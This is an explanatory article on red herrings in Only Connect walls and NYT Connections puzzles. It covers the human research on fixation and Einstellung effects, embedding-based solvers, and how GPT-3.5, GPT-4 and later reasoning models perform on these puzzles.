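# Red herrings in Only Connect and NYT Connections puzzles as a test of fixation in language models

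## How connection puzzles work and how they mislead

In a connection puzzle, the solver sorts sixteen words into four groups of four, each with a common theme. Only one arrangement is correct. The best-known versions are the Connecting Wall, a round in the British television quiz *Only Connect*, which has run since 2008, and Connections, a daily game that the New York Times launched on June 12, 2023. In both games the makers include red herrings, which are words that plausibly fit a group other than their own.

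Since 2023 researchers have given these puzzles to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings*, published 618 walls from *Only Connect* as a test. They suspected that red herrings might cause fixation in models, as psychologists have seen in people, in which a wrong idea comes to mind first and blocks the search for others. But a model can also fail a puzzle because it never learned what the words have in common. Telling these two failures apart requires looking carefully at what the puzzles demand of a solver.

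### The rules of the two games

On *Only Connect*, a team of three has two and a half minutes to sort a wall of sixteen clues into four groups, selecting four clues at a time on a touchscreen. Wrong guesses only use up time until the team has found two groups. It then has three chances to find the remaining two, and the wall freezes if those run out. Afterwards the team names the connection in each group, and it can score for a connection even if it failed to find the group. Each group found and each connection named earns a point, and a complete wall earns two bonus points, for a maximum of ten.

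Connections has no clock, and players never have to name a theme. They submit four words as a group. If the group is correct, it leaves the board and its theme appears. If only three of the words belong together, the game displays "One away!" but doesn't show which word is wrong. With two or fewer, players learn only that the guess was wrong. The fourth mistake ends the game.

Each group's colour marks its difficulty, from yellow (the easiest) through green and blue to purple, and players see the colour only once they have found the group. The help page, The New York Times' *Connections*, gives two sample groups, one of fish (bass, flounder, salmon, trout) and one of words that can follow "fire" (ant, drill, island, opal). The colours also mark different sorts of theme. Wyna Liu, who edits the game, told The Atlantic that purple is for wordplay, where the literal meanings of the words do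 not define the group, and that blue tends towards specialised trivia (reproduced in the blog post *an interview with wyna liu*, 2024). Yellow and green hold plainer sets, such as synonyms or things to take to the beach.

Guessing works better against a red herring in Only Connect than in Connections. Suppose five clues seem to fit one category. There are five ways to leave one out, and an Only Connect team can try them all in a few seconds. *Connections strategy* (Drang, 2023) describes such rapid guessing as common early in the round. In Connections, the same tactic can use up all four mistakes, so the player has to work out where the fifth word belongs. The one-away hint doesn't help much, because every wrong choice contains three right words and the intruder, and so produces the same message.

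### Why a group cannot be judged alone

There are 1,820 ways to choose four words from sixteen, as Todd, Merino and colleagues (2024), in *Missed Connections*, calculate. Four of those choices are correct, so a blind first guess succeeds about once in 455 attempts. The ways to divide the whole board are far more numerous:

C(16,4) × C(12,4) × C(8,4) × C(4,4) ÷ 4! = 2,627,625

Here C(16,4) is the number of ways to choose four items from sixteen. The product counts the ways to pick the groups in order, and dividing by 4! (which is 24) removes duplicates, because the order of the groups does not matter. Once the solver has one correct group, there are 5,775 ways to divide the other twelve words. After two correct groups, there are 35 ways to divide the remaining eight.

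These puzzles are hard to solve one group at a time because many of the 1,820 possible groups of four look correct. Four words can share a real and specific theme and still be wrong, because a group is right only if the other twelve words also form three valid groups. A solver can't check that by looking at the four words alone.

*NYT-CONNECTIONS* (Loredo Lopez, McDonald and Emami, 2024) gives an example from a published puzzle whose sixteen words include "Normal", "Standard" and "Benchmark". All three can describe the usual state of things, and a solver who notices this will probably think of a group such as "status quo" and look for a fourth member.

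The rest of the board includes "Dry", "Oily" and "Combination", which look unrelated until the solver remembers how cosmetics companies classify skin. The fourth common skin type is normal, but the solver has already put "Normal" in the status-quo group, and no other word on the board can complete the skin types. If "Normal" stays where it is, the whole division fails, however convincing the status-quo group seemed. Moving it completes the skin types, but the solver must then find another reading for "Standard" and "Benchmark".

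A solver can expose the decoy by counting the words that the tempting group leaves behind. Looking harder at "Normal", "Standard" and "Benchmark" would never have revealed a mistake, because the three words really are close in meaning. Counting the leftover words only helps if the solver knows that "combination" is a type of skin. Someone who doesn't know this sees three stray words and has no reason to give up "Normal". Their wrong answer looks exactly like that of someone who knew the fact but didn't use it.

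### Three ways to mislead

Puzzle makers and researchers use "red herring" for several things. The simplest is a single word that could fit two groups. Merino, Earle and colleagues (2024), in *Making New Connections*, call these overlap words and find two in the Connections puzzle of January 19, 2024. "Fudge" and "nuts" look like mild exclamations of annoyance, and the puzzle had a group of those, titled "Phooey!", but both words belonged with the sundae toppings.

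An overlap word often gives a category five candidates. The solver has identified the category correctly but must still decide which of the five words is needed to complete another group.

A decoy group is a different trap because it suggests a category that is not in the solution. Alavi Naeini and colleagues make the same distinction between red herring clues and red herring categories. On a wall from the eleventh series of *Only Connect*, the clues "Churchill", "Marx" and "Castro" suggest historical figures, but the wall had no such group. "Castro" belonged with Chelsea, Canal Street and Darlinghurst as gay villages, and "Churchill" with animals from advertisements. The solver has to abandon the category instead of just swapping a clue, as they could if five clues fitted a real category, and this is much closer to what psychologists mean by overcoming fixation.

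Connections also gives different feedback in the two cases. If five words fit a theme and the player picks the wrong four, the game usually shows the "one away" message, which confirms that the theme is right. The player gets no hint if the four words of a decoy come from four different groups.

Decoys are harder to identify than overlap words because some players notice them and others do not. Merino and colleagues point to "rats" and "woodchuck" on the January board, which might suggest rodents, and to "cherry" and "peppers", which might suggest red foods. A researcher who wants to count the decoys on a board has to judge what a solver is likely to notice.

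### How makers plant red herrings

The ambiguity in Connections is deliberate. According to the Times' help page, each puzzle is meant to be tricky because some words could fit several categories. Liu told Manges (2024), in *Connecting with the Editor of 'Connections', Wyna Liu ’14*, that when she builds a puzzle she is "almost trying to live inside the solver's head". Merino and colleagues, citing Liu's 2023 article for the Times, report that she varies the difficulty by changing how familiar the words are, how ambiguous their placement is, and what kinds of wordplay appear. They also quote Aronow and Levine, who wrote in the Times that more overlap makes a puzzle harder.

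An editor and a panel of testers then try each board. In InsideHook's *Connections Editor Wyna Liu Can Make or Break Your Day* (2025), Liu said she makes a swap if the testers all object to the colour of a category. The profile's writer, not Liu, says that she arranges the starting grid to misdirect. Merino and colleagues describe the layout as semi-random. They note that some boards spell out a phrase in the top row, but that the phrase is never one of the groups.

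These accounts describe what the makers intend. To see how players respond to red herrings, Merino and colleagues built a generator that plants them deliberately. It uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to propose a category and a pool of eight words that fit it. It then works in one of two ways.

In the "intentional overlap" method, GPT-4 generates other meanings for the words in the groups it has already made. It picks one of these meanings as the theme of the next group and proposes eight new words for it. The old word stays in its original group but also seems to fit the new one, so every group after the first has five candidates.

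The "false group" method starts with a group of four words that is not part of the solution. Each of these words, read in a different sense, becomes the seed of a new group, and the four new groups make up the puzzle. The finished board therefore contains five valid sets of four, one of which is a decoy with a word in each of the real groups.

The generator uses embeddings to cut each pool of eight words down to four. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, and words with similar uses get similar numbers. Researchers usually compare two embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are mostly unrelated. Merino and colleagues first tested this measure on 150 published Connections puzzles. The average similarity within a group fell as difficulty rose, from 0.40 for yellow to 0.35 for green, 0.29 for blue and 0.27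 for purple. Their generator therefore treats a set of four words with high similarity as easy and one with low similarity as hard.

They then recruited players through social media and collected 78 responses from 52 people. Each survey paired one generated puzzle with one from the Times, without saying which was which. Half of the false-group puzzles used a decoy that GPT-4 had invented, and the other half used a group from an old Times puzzle, such as the basketball teams "bucks", "heat", "jazz" and "nets". As a baseline, GPT-4 also wrote "one-step" puzzles from a single prompt.

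| Type of puzzle | Share of plays that ended in a solution |
|---|---|
| One-step | 58.06% |
| Intentional overlap | 31.25% |
| False group, invented by GPT-4 | 55.56% |
| False group, borrowed from the Times | 92.86% |
| Published Times puzzles | 69.07% |

In roughly half of the comparisons, players judged the generated puzzle at least as enjoyable, creative or difficult as its Times counterpart. The puzzles with invented decoys did best on enjoyment. Players preferred them to the Times puzzle in 42.86% of responses and called it a tie in another 14.29%. They rated the overlap puzzles harder than the Times puzzle in 60% of responses. Six players complained about ambiguity in the generated puzzles, while seven gave it as a reason for liking them.

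Overlap words greatly lowered the solve rate, but puzzles with invented decoys had about the same solve rate as one-step puzzles, which had no planned decoy. A board can therefore contain a decoy without being much harder, though the evidence is too limited to conclude that decoys are harmless. The study recorded only 194 plays across all five puzzle types and used only five puzzles, hand-picked by the researchers, for each method of planting red herrings. The one-step puzzles may also have been hard because of flaws, such as themes that did not quite fit their words.

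Merino and colleagues measured how often players fell for the decoys by counting "false group guesses", selections that included two or more words from the decoy. For every puzzle with an invented decoy, at least half of the plays contained such a guess, and for one puzzle all of them did. Three of the five borrowed decoys led to no false group guesses. Those three had similarity scores below 0.43, while the other two scored 0.51 and 0.60. The researchers' explanation is that a decoy has to be obvious to work, because players aren't distracted by a connection they don't notice.

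That is plausible, but the count is loose. Four words picked at random from sixteen will include at least two of any given four about 24% of the time, so a player who makes several wrong guesses for unrelated reasons is quite likely to register a false group guess. Players solved most of the borrowed-decoy puzzles without a mistake, which left no wrong guesses to count. Some of the gap between the two kinds of decoy may therefore reflect how easy the rest of the board was. The same problem will arise with language models, because a wrong answer can contain red herrings without being caused by them.

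### How researchers put the puzzles to a model

Experiments on language models use two main formats. In the one-shot format, the model submits all four groups at once and receives no feedback. In the turn-by-turn format, it guesses one group at a time, learns whether each guess was right, and may make a limited number of mistakes.

A model that plays turn by turn can start with the easiest group and then face a smaller board, as a human player does. In the one-shot format, a single misplaced word makes at least two groups wrong, the one it belongs to and the one it was put in, so a complete answer can never have exactly three groups right.

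Researchers have also changed the rules in ways that make scores hard to compare. Todd and colleagues allowed five wrong guesses, while the Times allows fewer than four. In another variant they tried, the model had to submit all four groups at once but could try again after a failure. Loredo Lopez and colleagues ran three versions: a single attempt, several attempts without the one-away hint, and several attempts with it.

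Some experiments ask the model for the groups straight away, while others ask for a chain of thought, which is reasoning that the model writes out before its answer. Todd and colleagues, for instance, told GPT-4 to explain the aim of the puzzle, propose a group and justify each of the four words before committing to it. Even with such an instruction, the model can still justify one group at a time without considering the other twelve words.

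Developers later used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its output succeeds, to train language models to produce long chains of thought before answering. These reasoning models do not need an instruction to think step by step. Before submitting a guess, such a model can write down the status-quo group, find that three skin types are left without a fourth, and start again.

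## Fixation in human problem solving

A solver who drops a tempting group and starts again has avoided what psychologists call fixation. The term comes from experiments on people done long before language models existed. Alavi Naeini and colleagues drew on two findings from those experiments, the fixation effect and the Einstellung effect.

### Luchins's water jars

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins published experiments in which people had to measure out an exact amount of water using three jars. Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022) gives one of his problems. Jar A holds 21 units, jar B holds 127 and jar C holds 3, and the goal is 100 units. The solver fills B, then pours from it once into A and twice into C:

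127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100

The same recipe, B − A − 2C, solves several more problems. Then comes one with jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a goal of 20. The recipe still works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but it is much quicker to fill A and then fill C from it once (23 − 3 = 20). Luchins found that people kept using the recipe, as *Reconstructing the Einstellung Effect* (Binz and Schulz, 2022) recounts. This tendency to apply a familiar method or association where a different one is needed is called the Einstellung effect, or mental set.

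A solver who misses a shortcut only has to pour a little more. The consequence is worse in what Luchins called an extinction problem, where the recipe fails altogether. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a goal of 25, the recipe leaves 42 units in jar B, while A − C gives 25. Anyone who can work out 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 can also work out 28 − 3, so weak arithmetic is unlikely to be why solvers get stuck.

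An experimenter also needs people with less practice, or none, to show that practice causes the fixation. Crooks and McNeil varied the number of practice problems from zero upwards in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*. They found that more practice made performance worse, although Luchins had reported anecdotally that extra practice made no difference.

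Luchins had to teach people the method that later misled them, but connection puzzles rely on misleading associations that solvers already have. The most similar task in psychology is a word test.

### Mednick's test and misleading clues

Mednick introduced the Remote Associates Test in 1962. Participants see three cue words and try to find a fourth that links to all of them. For "tennis", "same" and "head", the answer is "match". The links can differ in kind. A tennis match is a contest, "match" is close in meaning to "same", and a match head is part of a matchstick. Psychologists often use the test to measure creativity.

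The task resembles naming the connection in one group of an *Only Connect* wall, but it is easier in one respect because the solver already knows which words belong together. It is also useful for research because the standard problems do not depend on planted red herrings, so an experimenter can add and remove misleading material.

Smith and Blankenship (1989), in *Incubation effects*, had already tested misleading clues with another kind of puzzle, the rebus, in which the arrangement of words or pictures stands for a phrase. For example, "you just me" stands for "just between you and me". In four experiments, they showed misleading clues with some of the puzzles. The clues lowered people's initial performance. They then gave people a second try at the puzzles they had missed.

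People who came back after a break did better than those who kept working, an improvement psychologists call incubation. The groups that gained most had also forgotten more of the misleading clues. Smith and Blankenship proposed that retrieving a wrong answer makes the right one harder to reach, and that forgetting the wrong answer removes the obstacle. The link between forgetting and success fits this account but doesn't prove it, because people would forget more during a longer break even if something else about the break helped them.

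In 1991 the same two psychologists used Mednick's test and drew people's attention to meanings of the cue words that did not lead to the solution. *Negative Effects of Domain Knowledge on Creative Problem Solving* (Wiley, 1997) reports that people then solved significantly fewer problems, and that this effect faded after a break. Not every laboratory has found that breaks help. *Does incubation enhance problem solving?*, a review that pools the results of many experiments, reports a positive effect overall, but a smaller one for word puzzles than for tasks that require many different ideas.

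### Whether stronger memories block more

If remembering a wrong answer blocks the right one, remembering it better should block the right one more. Beda and Smith (2018) tested this prediction in *Chasing red herrings*. They noted that the opposite was also possible, because a person who recalls a wrong answer quickly might also reject it quickly and have more time to search for the right one.

One of their problems had the cues "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake", with the answer "cheese". Each cue was paired with a red herring, a word related to the cue but not to the answer: "hut", "chocolate" and "icing". In the first experiment, 133 students memorised these pairs for 36 problems. For half of the problems, they also practised recalling the red herrings twice. They then had 15 seconds to solve each problem, with no mention of the earlier tasks. The extra practice lowered the solution rate by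 about four percentage points. Because the students had studied red herrings for every problem, the experiment could not show how much the red herrings lowered the solution rate in total.

A second experiment, with 89 students and 24 problems, added the missing baseline: eight problems for which the students had studied no red herrings. For the other sixteen, the students learned the red herrings in sets of three, each set shown against a photograph of a place. The cue words later appeared either on the same photograph or on one the students had never seen.

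| Condition | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No red herrings studied | 53.9% |
| Red herrings studied, new photograph | 50.6% |
| Red herrings studied, same photograph | 45.6% |

The small gap between the top two rows could easily be chance, but the original photograph, which reminded students of the red herrings, reliably lowered the rate. Beda and Smith rotated the problems across three groups of students so that each problem appeared in every condition. Harder problems in the bottom row therefore can't explain the drop.

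The students gave a red herring as their answer on only 1.85% of problems in the first experiment and 0.79% in the second. Most of them evidently knew that "hut" was wrong but still had more trouble finding "cheese". Counting only the red herrings given as answers would have missed nearly all of the effect. Connection puzzles differ because a player can submit a decoy group believing it is correct. A low score on them can therefore come from either of two failures, accepting a wrong answer or being blocked by one the player has already rejected.

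Smith and Beda (2019) followed up in *Old Problems in New Contexts* by studying how people escape fixation. After similar training, students solved 42% of the problems in one experiment and 44% in another, against a published norm of 60%. That norm comes from different people in another study, so this comparison is looser than the one in the table. The students then retried each problem, either almost immediately or two to three minutes later. After the longer delay, they solved more of the problems they had first missed. A new photograph helped further, but only after the delay.

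### Knowledge as a source of fixation

Beda and Smith had to supply their red herrings, whereas Wiley looked for people whose existing knowledge would mislead them. Her 1997 paper used word problems in which the first cue suggested a baseball term. "Plate", "broken" and "rest" have the answer "home", which a baseball fan thinks of immediately because of home plate. In the misleading version, the third word was "shot" and the answer was "glass". The words appeared one at a time, so "home" fitted until the third appeared.

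Wiley gave 24 students a baseball quiz and divided them into two groups of twelve. Each student tried ten neutral problems, five problems where the baseball answer was right, and five where it was misleading.

| Type of problem | Solved, low baseball knowledge | Solved, high baseball knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50% | 50% |
| Baseball answer correct | 40% | 38% |
| Baseball answer misleading | 40% | 15% |

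The groups did equally well on neutral problems, so the fans were probably not just worse at word puzzles. The low-knowledge students also recognised all the baseball terms in a separate test, but they were less familiar with the game, which helped them on the misleading problems. The fans gave baseball-related wrong answers on 31% of these problems and the low-knowledge students on 11%, though with so few people that difference could be chance.

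Wiley (1998) developed the argument in three experiments in *Expertise as mental set*. *Inflexibility of experts* reports a similar effect in chess. When a position had both a familiar solution and a better, less familiar one, the familiar solution kept even experts from finding the better one, and their performance fell to about the level of players three standard deviations below them in skill.

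Missing knowledge can't explain these failures. Wiley's fans did worse because they knew more.

### What the experiments have in common

In each case the psychologists compared performance with and without the source of the wrong idea. Smith and Blankenship, and later Beda and Smith, did this most directly by giving the same problems with and without misleading words. If the solution rate drops when the misleading words are present, they are responsible, since nothing else about the problem has changed. In the water jar experiments, the experimenter varied the practice and kept the test problem the same. Wiley's first experiment was a weaker comparison, because people with different levels of baseball knowledge may also have differed in other ways. Her second experiment added the direct comparison by showing half of the participants the misleading associations beforehand.

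An ordinary connection puzzle has no matching version without red herrings, because its red herrings also belong to real groups and can't be removed without changing the rest of the puzzle. Without a comparison, a low score shows that the puzzles are hard for a model, but not that red herrings make them hard. Alavi Naeini and colleagues made altered versions of their Only Connect Wall (OCW) dataset to get around this problem.

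### Three behaviours that could count as fixation

In a language model, "fixation" could mean at least three things: choosing a decoy group in the only attempt allowed, persisting with a decoy after learning that the guess was wrong, or considering no alternative in the written reasoning. A model can do any one of these without the others, so each needs separate evidence.

To show that a decoy causes wrong answers in a single attempt, a researcher needs matched boards with and without the decoy, with equally hard real groups in both. It also helps to check that the model can identify the real themes when shown each group separately. Even a large drop in score would show only that the decoy attracted the model. Without feedback, the experiment can't show whether the model would have changed its answer.

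Measuring persistence requires the turn-by-turn format and a record of every guess. The clearest sign of persistence is submitting the same four words again. Swapping a single word is harder to interpret, because it is the sensible next move after a "one away" message. But if the game gives such messages and none appears, any guess that keeps three of the four words must be wrong. A model that makes such a guess has failed to use the feedback, but it might not be fixated on the decoy, because it may handle feedback just as badly after an ordinary wrong guess. The researcher therefore has to compare what the model does after decoy guesses with what it does after other wrong guesses.

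To analyze the written reasoning, someone has to decide in advance what counts as considering an alternative, then read the chains of thought. If a model considers no alternatives on a decoy board, that means little if it also considers none on boards without decoys. The text is also an incomplete record of how the model reached its answer. A model may write down an alternative that has no effect on the answer, or answer well without mentioning the options it did not choose. A stronger test would change the reasoning itself, for example by starting it with the decoy on some runs and a neutral sentence on others, then comparing scores. This would be close to what Smith and Blankenship did with people.

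### Why similar errors can have different causes

Even among people, similar scores can have different causes. Wiley's second experiment had 40 participants, some of whom saw the misleading associations beforehand. In that group, people who knew little about baseball solved 32% of the misleading problems, and people who knew a lot solved 36%. Judging by these scores, both found the problems about equally hard.

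The low-knowledge participants and the fans diverged when they tried again. Among the low-knowledge participants, those who took a ten-minute break solved 27% of the misleading problems they had missed, compared with 11% for those who continued immediately. The fans showed the reverse pattern, solving 9% after a break and 30% without one. Wiley attributes this to a recently planted association fading with time, whereas a fan's knowledge brings back the wrong answer whenever the problem reappears. Each percentage is based on about five people, so the exact sizes are not very reliable, but across all the problems the effect of a break differed significantly between the two levels of knowledge.

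There is even less reason to assume a human cause when a language model makes the error. Waiting ten minutes between requests has no effect on a model if its training and input stay the same. Starting a new conversation removes an earlier wrong guess from the input, but this is not the gradual forgetting that Smith and Blankenship had in mind. People may also differ in how well they suppress unwanted memories. *Escaping mental fixation* cites evidence that people are better at overcoming fixation on Mednick's test if recalling some memories makes them forget more of the competing ones. A model could submit the same wrong group as a person without any similar memory process, because the four words often appear in similar contexts in its training text.

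## Solving by surface similarity

A program that only compares embeddings shows how well the puzzles can be solved by word association alone. It groups the words whose embeddings are most similar. Its mistakes are not fixation in the psychologists' sense, because it doesn't start with an idea that it must then discard, and it never names a theme. A language model that grouped words the same way would also choose decoys.

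The results for these solvers date from 2023 and 2024. MPNet, the best embedding model on the Times puzzles, and E5-base, the best on the *Only Connect* walls, have only about 110 million parameters each. Reasoning models have since done far better. In lechmazur's *NYT Connections LLM Benchmark*, o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, scored 87.1 on 436 Times puzzles.

### Ranking every group of four

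Todd and colleagues gave each word on the board an embedding and scored all 1,820 possible groups of four. A group's score is the average cosine similarity of its six pairs:

S(a, b, c, d) = [cos(a,b) + cos(a,c) + cos(a,d) + cos(b,c) + cos(b,d) + cos(c,d)] ÷ 6

Here cos(a,b) is the dot product of the two embeddings divided by the product of their lengths. The program guesses the group with the highest score. If the guess is right, the program removes those four words and continues with the rest. If it is wrong, the program tries the next group on the list. It does not use the "one away" message.

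The board with the skin types shows how a decoy can rank highest. It contains "Standard", "Benchmark", "Yardstick" and "Gauge", which form a real group of measures, as well as "Normal". The similarities below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Group | Similarities of the six pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, Standard, Benchmark, Yardstick (decoy) | 0.55, 0.30, 0.20, 0.60, 0.40, 0.50 | 0.425 |
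| Gauge, Standard, Benchmark, Yardstick (correct) | 0.30, 0.35, 0.35, 0.60, 0.40, 0.50 | 0.417 |
| Normal, Dry, Oily, Combination (correct) | 0.30, 0.20, 0.20, 0.45, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.233 |

The program guesses the decoy, fails, and then finds the measures. The skin types rank much lower, because "combination" rarely refers to skin and its embedding reflects all its uses. They still have to outscore every other group of four from the twelve remaining words.

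The top two groups in the table share three words, and so three of their six pairs. Because of this kind of overlap, variants of a high-scoring group tend to score well too, and the program often follows a wrong guess with similar ones. Each group has 48 variants that differ from it by one word. If a wrong guess does not produce a "one away" message, all 48 must be wrong, but the program keeps trying them.

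A decoy can score as high on measured similarity as a real group. The decoys that GPT-4 invented for Merino and colleagues had an average MPNet similarity of 0.52, well above the 0.40 average for published yellow groups. This is partly because the generator chose the four most similar words from each pool for its decoy. Scores also vary a lot within a colour. The standard deviation for yellow groups is about 0.17, more than the gap between the yellow and purple averages.

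An embedding solver is simple enough that Wang, Dodds and Dodds, in *Solving Connections*, ask students to write one as homework. They also ask students to consider whether "brush", "dress", "tidy" and "neat" make a better group than "brush", "dress", "key" and "pocket". A solver that averages the similarities between words will probably favour the group with "tidy" and "neat", whether or not it is correct.

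### True links with low ranks

Todd and colleagues compared four embedding models. The best, MPNet, solved 11.6% of the puzzles when allowed five wrong guesses on each. For every model except BERT, success fell steadily from the yellow groups to the purple ones. With a limit of 500 wrong guesses, MPNet solved over half of the puzzles within 29 and all of them within 417.

The main result almost certainly rests on 250 puzzles, though the paper is inconsistent about the number. It describes a dataset of 250, covering June 12, 2023 to February 16, 2024, but its discussion of the longer run refers to "the 150 puzzles". The dates span exactly 250 days, and 11.6% of 250 is 29, whereas 11.6% of 150 is not a whole number. The longer run may have used either number.

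A program that guessed at random under the same rules, without repeating a group, would make about 475 wrong guesses per puzzle on average. MPNet made fewer than that even on its worst puzzle. The embedding clearly holds information about the true groups, but it often ranks them below dozens of wrong ones, which is too low to help a player limited to four mistakes.

The program can solve every puzzle eventually even if the embedding misses some links. Once it has found two groups, the last eight words allow only 68 wrong choices of four, so it can find the rest by trying them all. A theme such as words that sound like letters ("are", "why", "sea", "queue") may not show up in the similarities, but the program will still get that group by elimination. Todd and colleagues conclude, with suitable caution, that the embeddings capture the links "at least weakly".

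It is also unclear how many of the higher-ranked wrong groups were decoys that a person would recognise. Each board has 1,816 wrong groups, and some will score well by chance. Todd and colleagues counted the wrong guesses but did not separate plausible categories from chance combinations.

A decoy group usually leaves words that fit together poorly, which a program might detect by scoring the whole board. Todd and colleagues ranked all 2,627,625 complete divisions by adding the average similarities of the four groups in each. With five failed submissions allowed, MPNet solved 32 of the 250 puzzles (12.8%), compared with 29 without whole-board ranking, a difference that could easily be chance. With 500 failures allowed, it solved 108, far more than random guessing would among so many divisions.

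Adding up each group's average similarity only partly accounts for the leftover words, because a decoy group of very similar words can raise the total by more than the incoherent group it leaves behind lowers it.

### A penalty for similar words left outside

Loredo Lopez and colleagues built a more elaborate solver to imitate a player's first, intuitive approach. It scores each group as S = G − P, where G measures how well the four words fit together and P penalises similarity to the words outside the group. The fit has three parts:

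G = 0.4 × I + 0.3 × s + 0.3 × V

I is the negative sum of the four embeddings' squared distances from their average, so tighter groups score higher. The second part, s, is the lowest cosine similarity between any two words in the group, so a single misfit lowers it. V is the average pairwise similarity divided by one plus the variance, which slightly favours groups whose pairs are all about equally close.

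This is mostly the earlier method in another form. If all the embeddings have length 1, the sum of squared distances for four words, I, equals 3 × (1 − average cosine similarity), so ranking groups by I gives the same order as ranking them by Todd and colleagues' average.

The new term, P, is the average cosine similarity between the group's centre and each word outside the group. It is meant to penalise groups that are too generic, but it does little to stop the program from choosing an overlap word. Suppose the program chooses "Normal", "Standard", "Benchmark" and "Yardstick" and leaves out "Gauge". If "Gauge" has a similarity of 0.5 to the group's centre, compared with 0.1 for an unrelated word, it raises the average over twelve words by only about 0.03. Replacing "Normal" with "Gauge" to make the correct group doesn't avoid the penalty either, because "Normal" is then the similar word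 left out.

The solver then uses a beam search to find a complete answer. It scores every possible first group and keeps the ten best. It extends each of these with every possible second group, again keeps the ten partial solutions with the highest total scores, and continues until all sixteen words are placed. Keeping ten gives the solver some chance to recover from a tempting first group, but less if most of the ten are variants of the same decoy.

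Given several attempts at each of 100 medium-difficulty puzzles, the solver found 53 of the 400 groups, or 13.25%. This isn't comparable with MPNet's 11.6%, which is the share of whole puzzles solved. With one attempt per puzzle, the solver completed one of the 100. The one-away hints made no difference to its score, as expected, because its procedure doesn't use them.

Loredo Lopez and colleagues also tested the parts of G separately. Using I alone gave the same 13.25%, so the extra measures of fit added nothing to the score. Using only s and V gave 9.25%. They did not report a version without P, so the penalty's contribution is unknown.

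They considered the solver's score "not far behind" that of the weakest language model they tested, and suggested that language models work somewhere between pattern matching and deliberate reasoning. But two solvers can reach similar totals in different ways. Comparing their wrong groups puzzle by puzzle would give better evidence. If a language model chose the embedding solver's top-ranked decoys much more often than other wrong groups, surface similarity would be a good explanation of its errors.

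### Embeddings on the Only Connect walls

The walls from *Only Connect* were even harder for embeddings. Alavi Naeini and colleagues used a clustering program that divides the sixteen clues into four sets of four, placing each clue close to the centre of its set. They ran it sixteen times for each embedding model, shuffling the clues before each run, and averaged the results.

The best model, E5-base, solved one of the 494 test walls and found 89 of the 1,976 groups. Human contestants solved 285 walls. MPNet found only 50 groups, fewer than the 68 found with GloVe, an older and simpler word embedding.

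Several things could explain why these scores are so much lower than those on the Times puzzles. The clustering program had only one attempt at each wall. Many *Only Connect* clues are names or phrases, and the researchers had to represent each phrase by averaging the embeddings of its words. About a tenth of the clues were missing from the vocabularies of the older word embeddings.

Alavi Naeini and colleagues rebuilt each test wall from groups taken from four different walls, which removed most of the planted red herrings. E5-base then found 249 groups, nearly three times as many as before, but this was still only about 13% of the total, and the model solved only 8 walls. The red herrings had made the task much harder for the embeddings, but most of the true groups were too loosely related for this method even without them.

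In three errors, the word embeddings GloVe and FastText matched a clue by a common association instead of the rarer one needed to solve the wall. GloVe placed "Suspension" with types of bridge, though the wall used it as a term from musical harmony. It also put "Lord" near "God", "Heavens" and "Grief", which can all follow "Good", although the clue referred to Thomas Lord, after whom the cricket ground is named. FastText grouped "Tara" with girls' names instead of linking it to the Hill of Tara, where the Irish crowned their kings.

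The embeddings described so far represent each clue by itself, so "Gala" gets the same numbers whether the wall is about apples or swimming. One might expect context to help. Alavi Naeini and colleagues also tried contextual embeddings, in which a word's numbers depend on the text around it. They joined all sixteen clues into one pseudo-sentence and took each clue's embedding from that.

E5-base found 89 correct groups when it processed each clue separately, but only 46 when it processed each clue together with the others on the wall. On one wall, it correctly placed "Shop" among British slang words for "betray" when it processed the clues separately. With context, the other clues led it to group "Shop" with words that follow "Photo", as in "Photoshop".

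The researchers suggest that a jumble of clues is too unlike the sentences these models were trained on, and that neighbouring clues add noise. Context did help on another wall, where BERT-large found three of the four groups with it and none without it. Even with context, the model put "Rembrandt" near other Dutch painters, although the clue belonged with brands of toothpaste.

### When the order of the words gives away the answer

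Besides similarity, a solver can follow other surface cues, such as word order. In an early test of ChatGPT, Perowne and Iancu reported that GPT-3.5 solved 65% of the first 60 Connections puzzles with one attempt at each. Todd and colleagues repeated the test with the words shuffled, using the same prompt with added formatting instructions, and GPT-3.5 Turbo solved two of the 60 (3.33%).

Perowne and Iancu had listed the words by group, with the four yellow words first, then the four green ones, and so on. When Todd and colleagues did the same, the success rate rose to 65%, or 39 puzzles. They had changed only the word order, so it must account for nearly all of the original score.

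With the words listed group by group, a program could solve every puzzle by splitting the list after every fourth word, without knowing what any word means. GPT-3.5 still failed 21 of the 60 puzzles.

A correct answer would not have revealed the problem, even though the prompt asked for a name for each group. It is much easier to name what four adjacent words have in common than to find those four words among sixteen, so the model may have grouped the words without using their connection and come up with a plausible theme afterwards.

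Shuffling the words keeps their order from revealing the answer, but a random order can still place a decoy's words side by side. Alavi Naeini and colleagues averaged their embedding results over sixteen orders for a similar reason. They did not do this for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because of the cost, so they could not say how much those models' scores depended on clue order.

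## What happens when the red herrings are removed

GPT-4 found about three times as many groups on the *Only Connect* walls as the best embedding model, but it almost never solved a whole wall. Alavi Naeini and colleagues suspected that red herrings were the cause, so they built two versions of their dataset with fewer of them. Scores rose on both, but other things changed along with the red herrings, so the improvement may not be due to their removal alone.

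### GPT-4 and the contestants

The 618 walls in OCW come from fifteen series of the show. The researchers copied the clues and solutions from fan websites, then watched every episode to record which groups the contestants found and which connections they named. They took examples from 62 walls, used another 62 to develop their prompts, and kept the remaining 494 for the test.

The researchers tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each prompt contained instructions, zero to ten solved walls as examples, and the sixteen clues in random order. The model had to reply with four lines of four clues. A limit of 144 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) left little room beyond the answer, so neither model could write out a grouping and then revise it. They left chain-of-thought prompting for later work.

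| Solver | Walls solved, of 494 | Groups found, of 1,976 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, best results | 2 | 149 |
| GPT-4, best results | 7 | 272 |
| Contestants | 285 | 1,405 |

GPT-4's two figures come from different prompts, one with five examples and one with three. Random grouping would find about four correct groups across all the walls, so GPT-4 clearly recognised some of the connections. However, it solved only 1.4% of the walls, while the contestants solved 58%.

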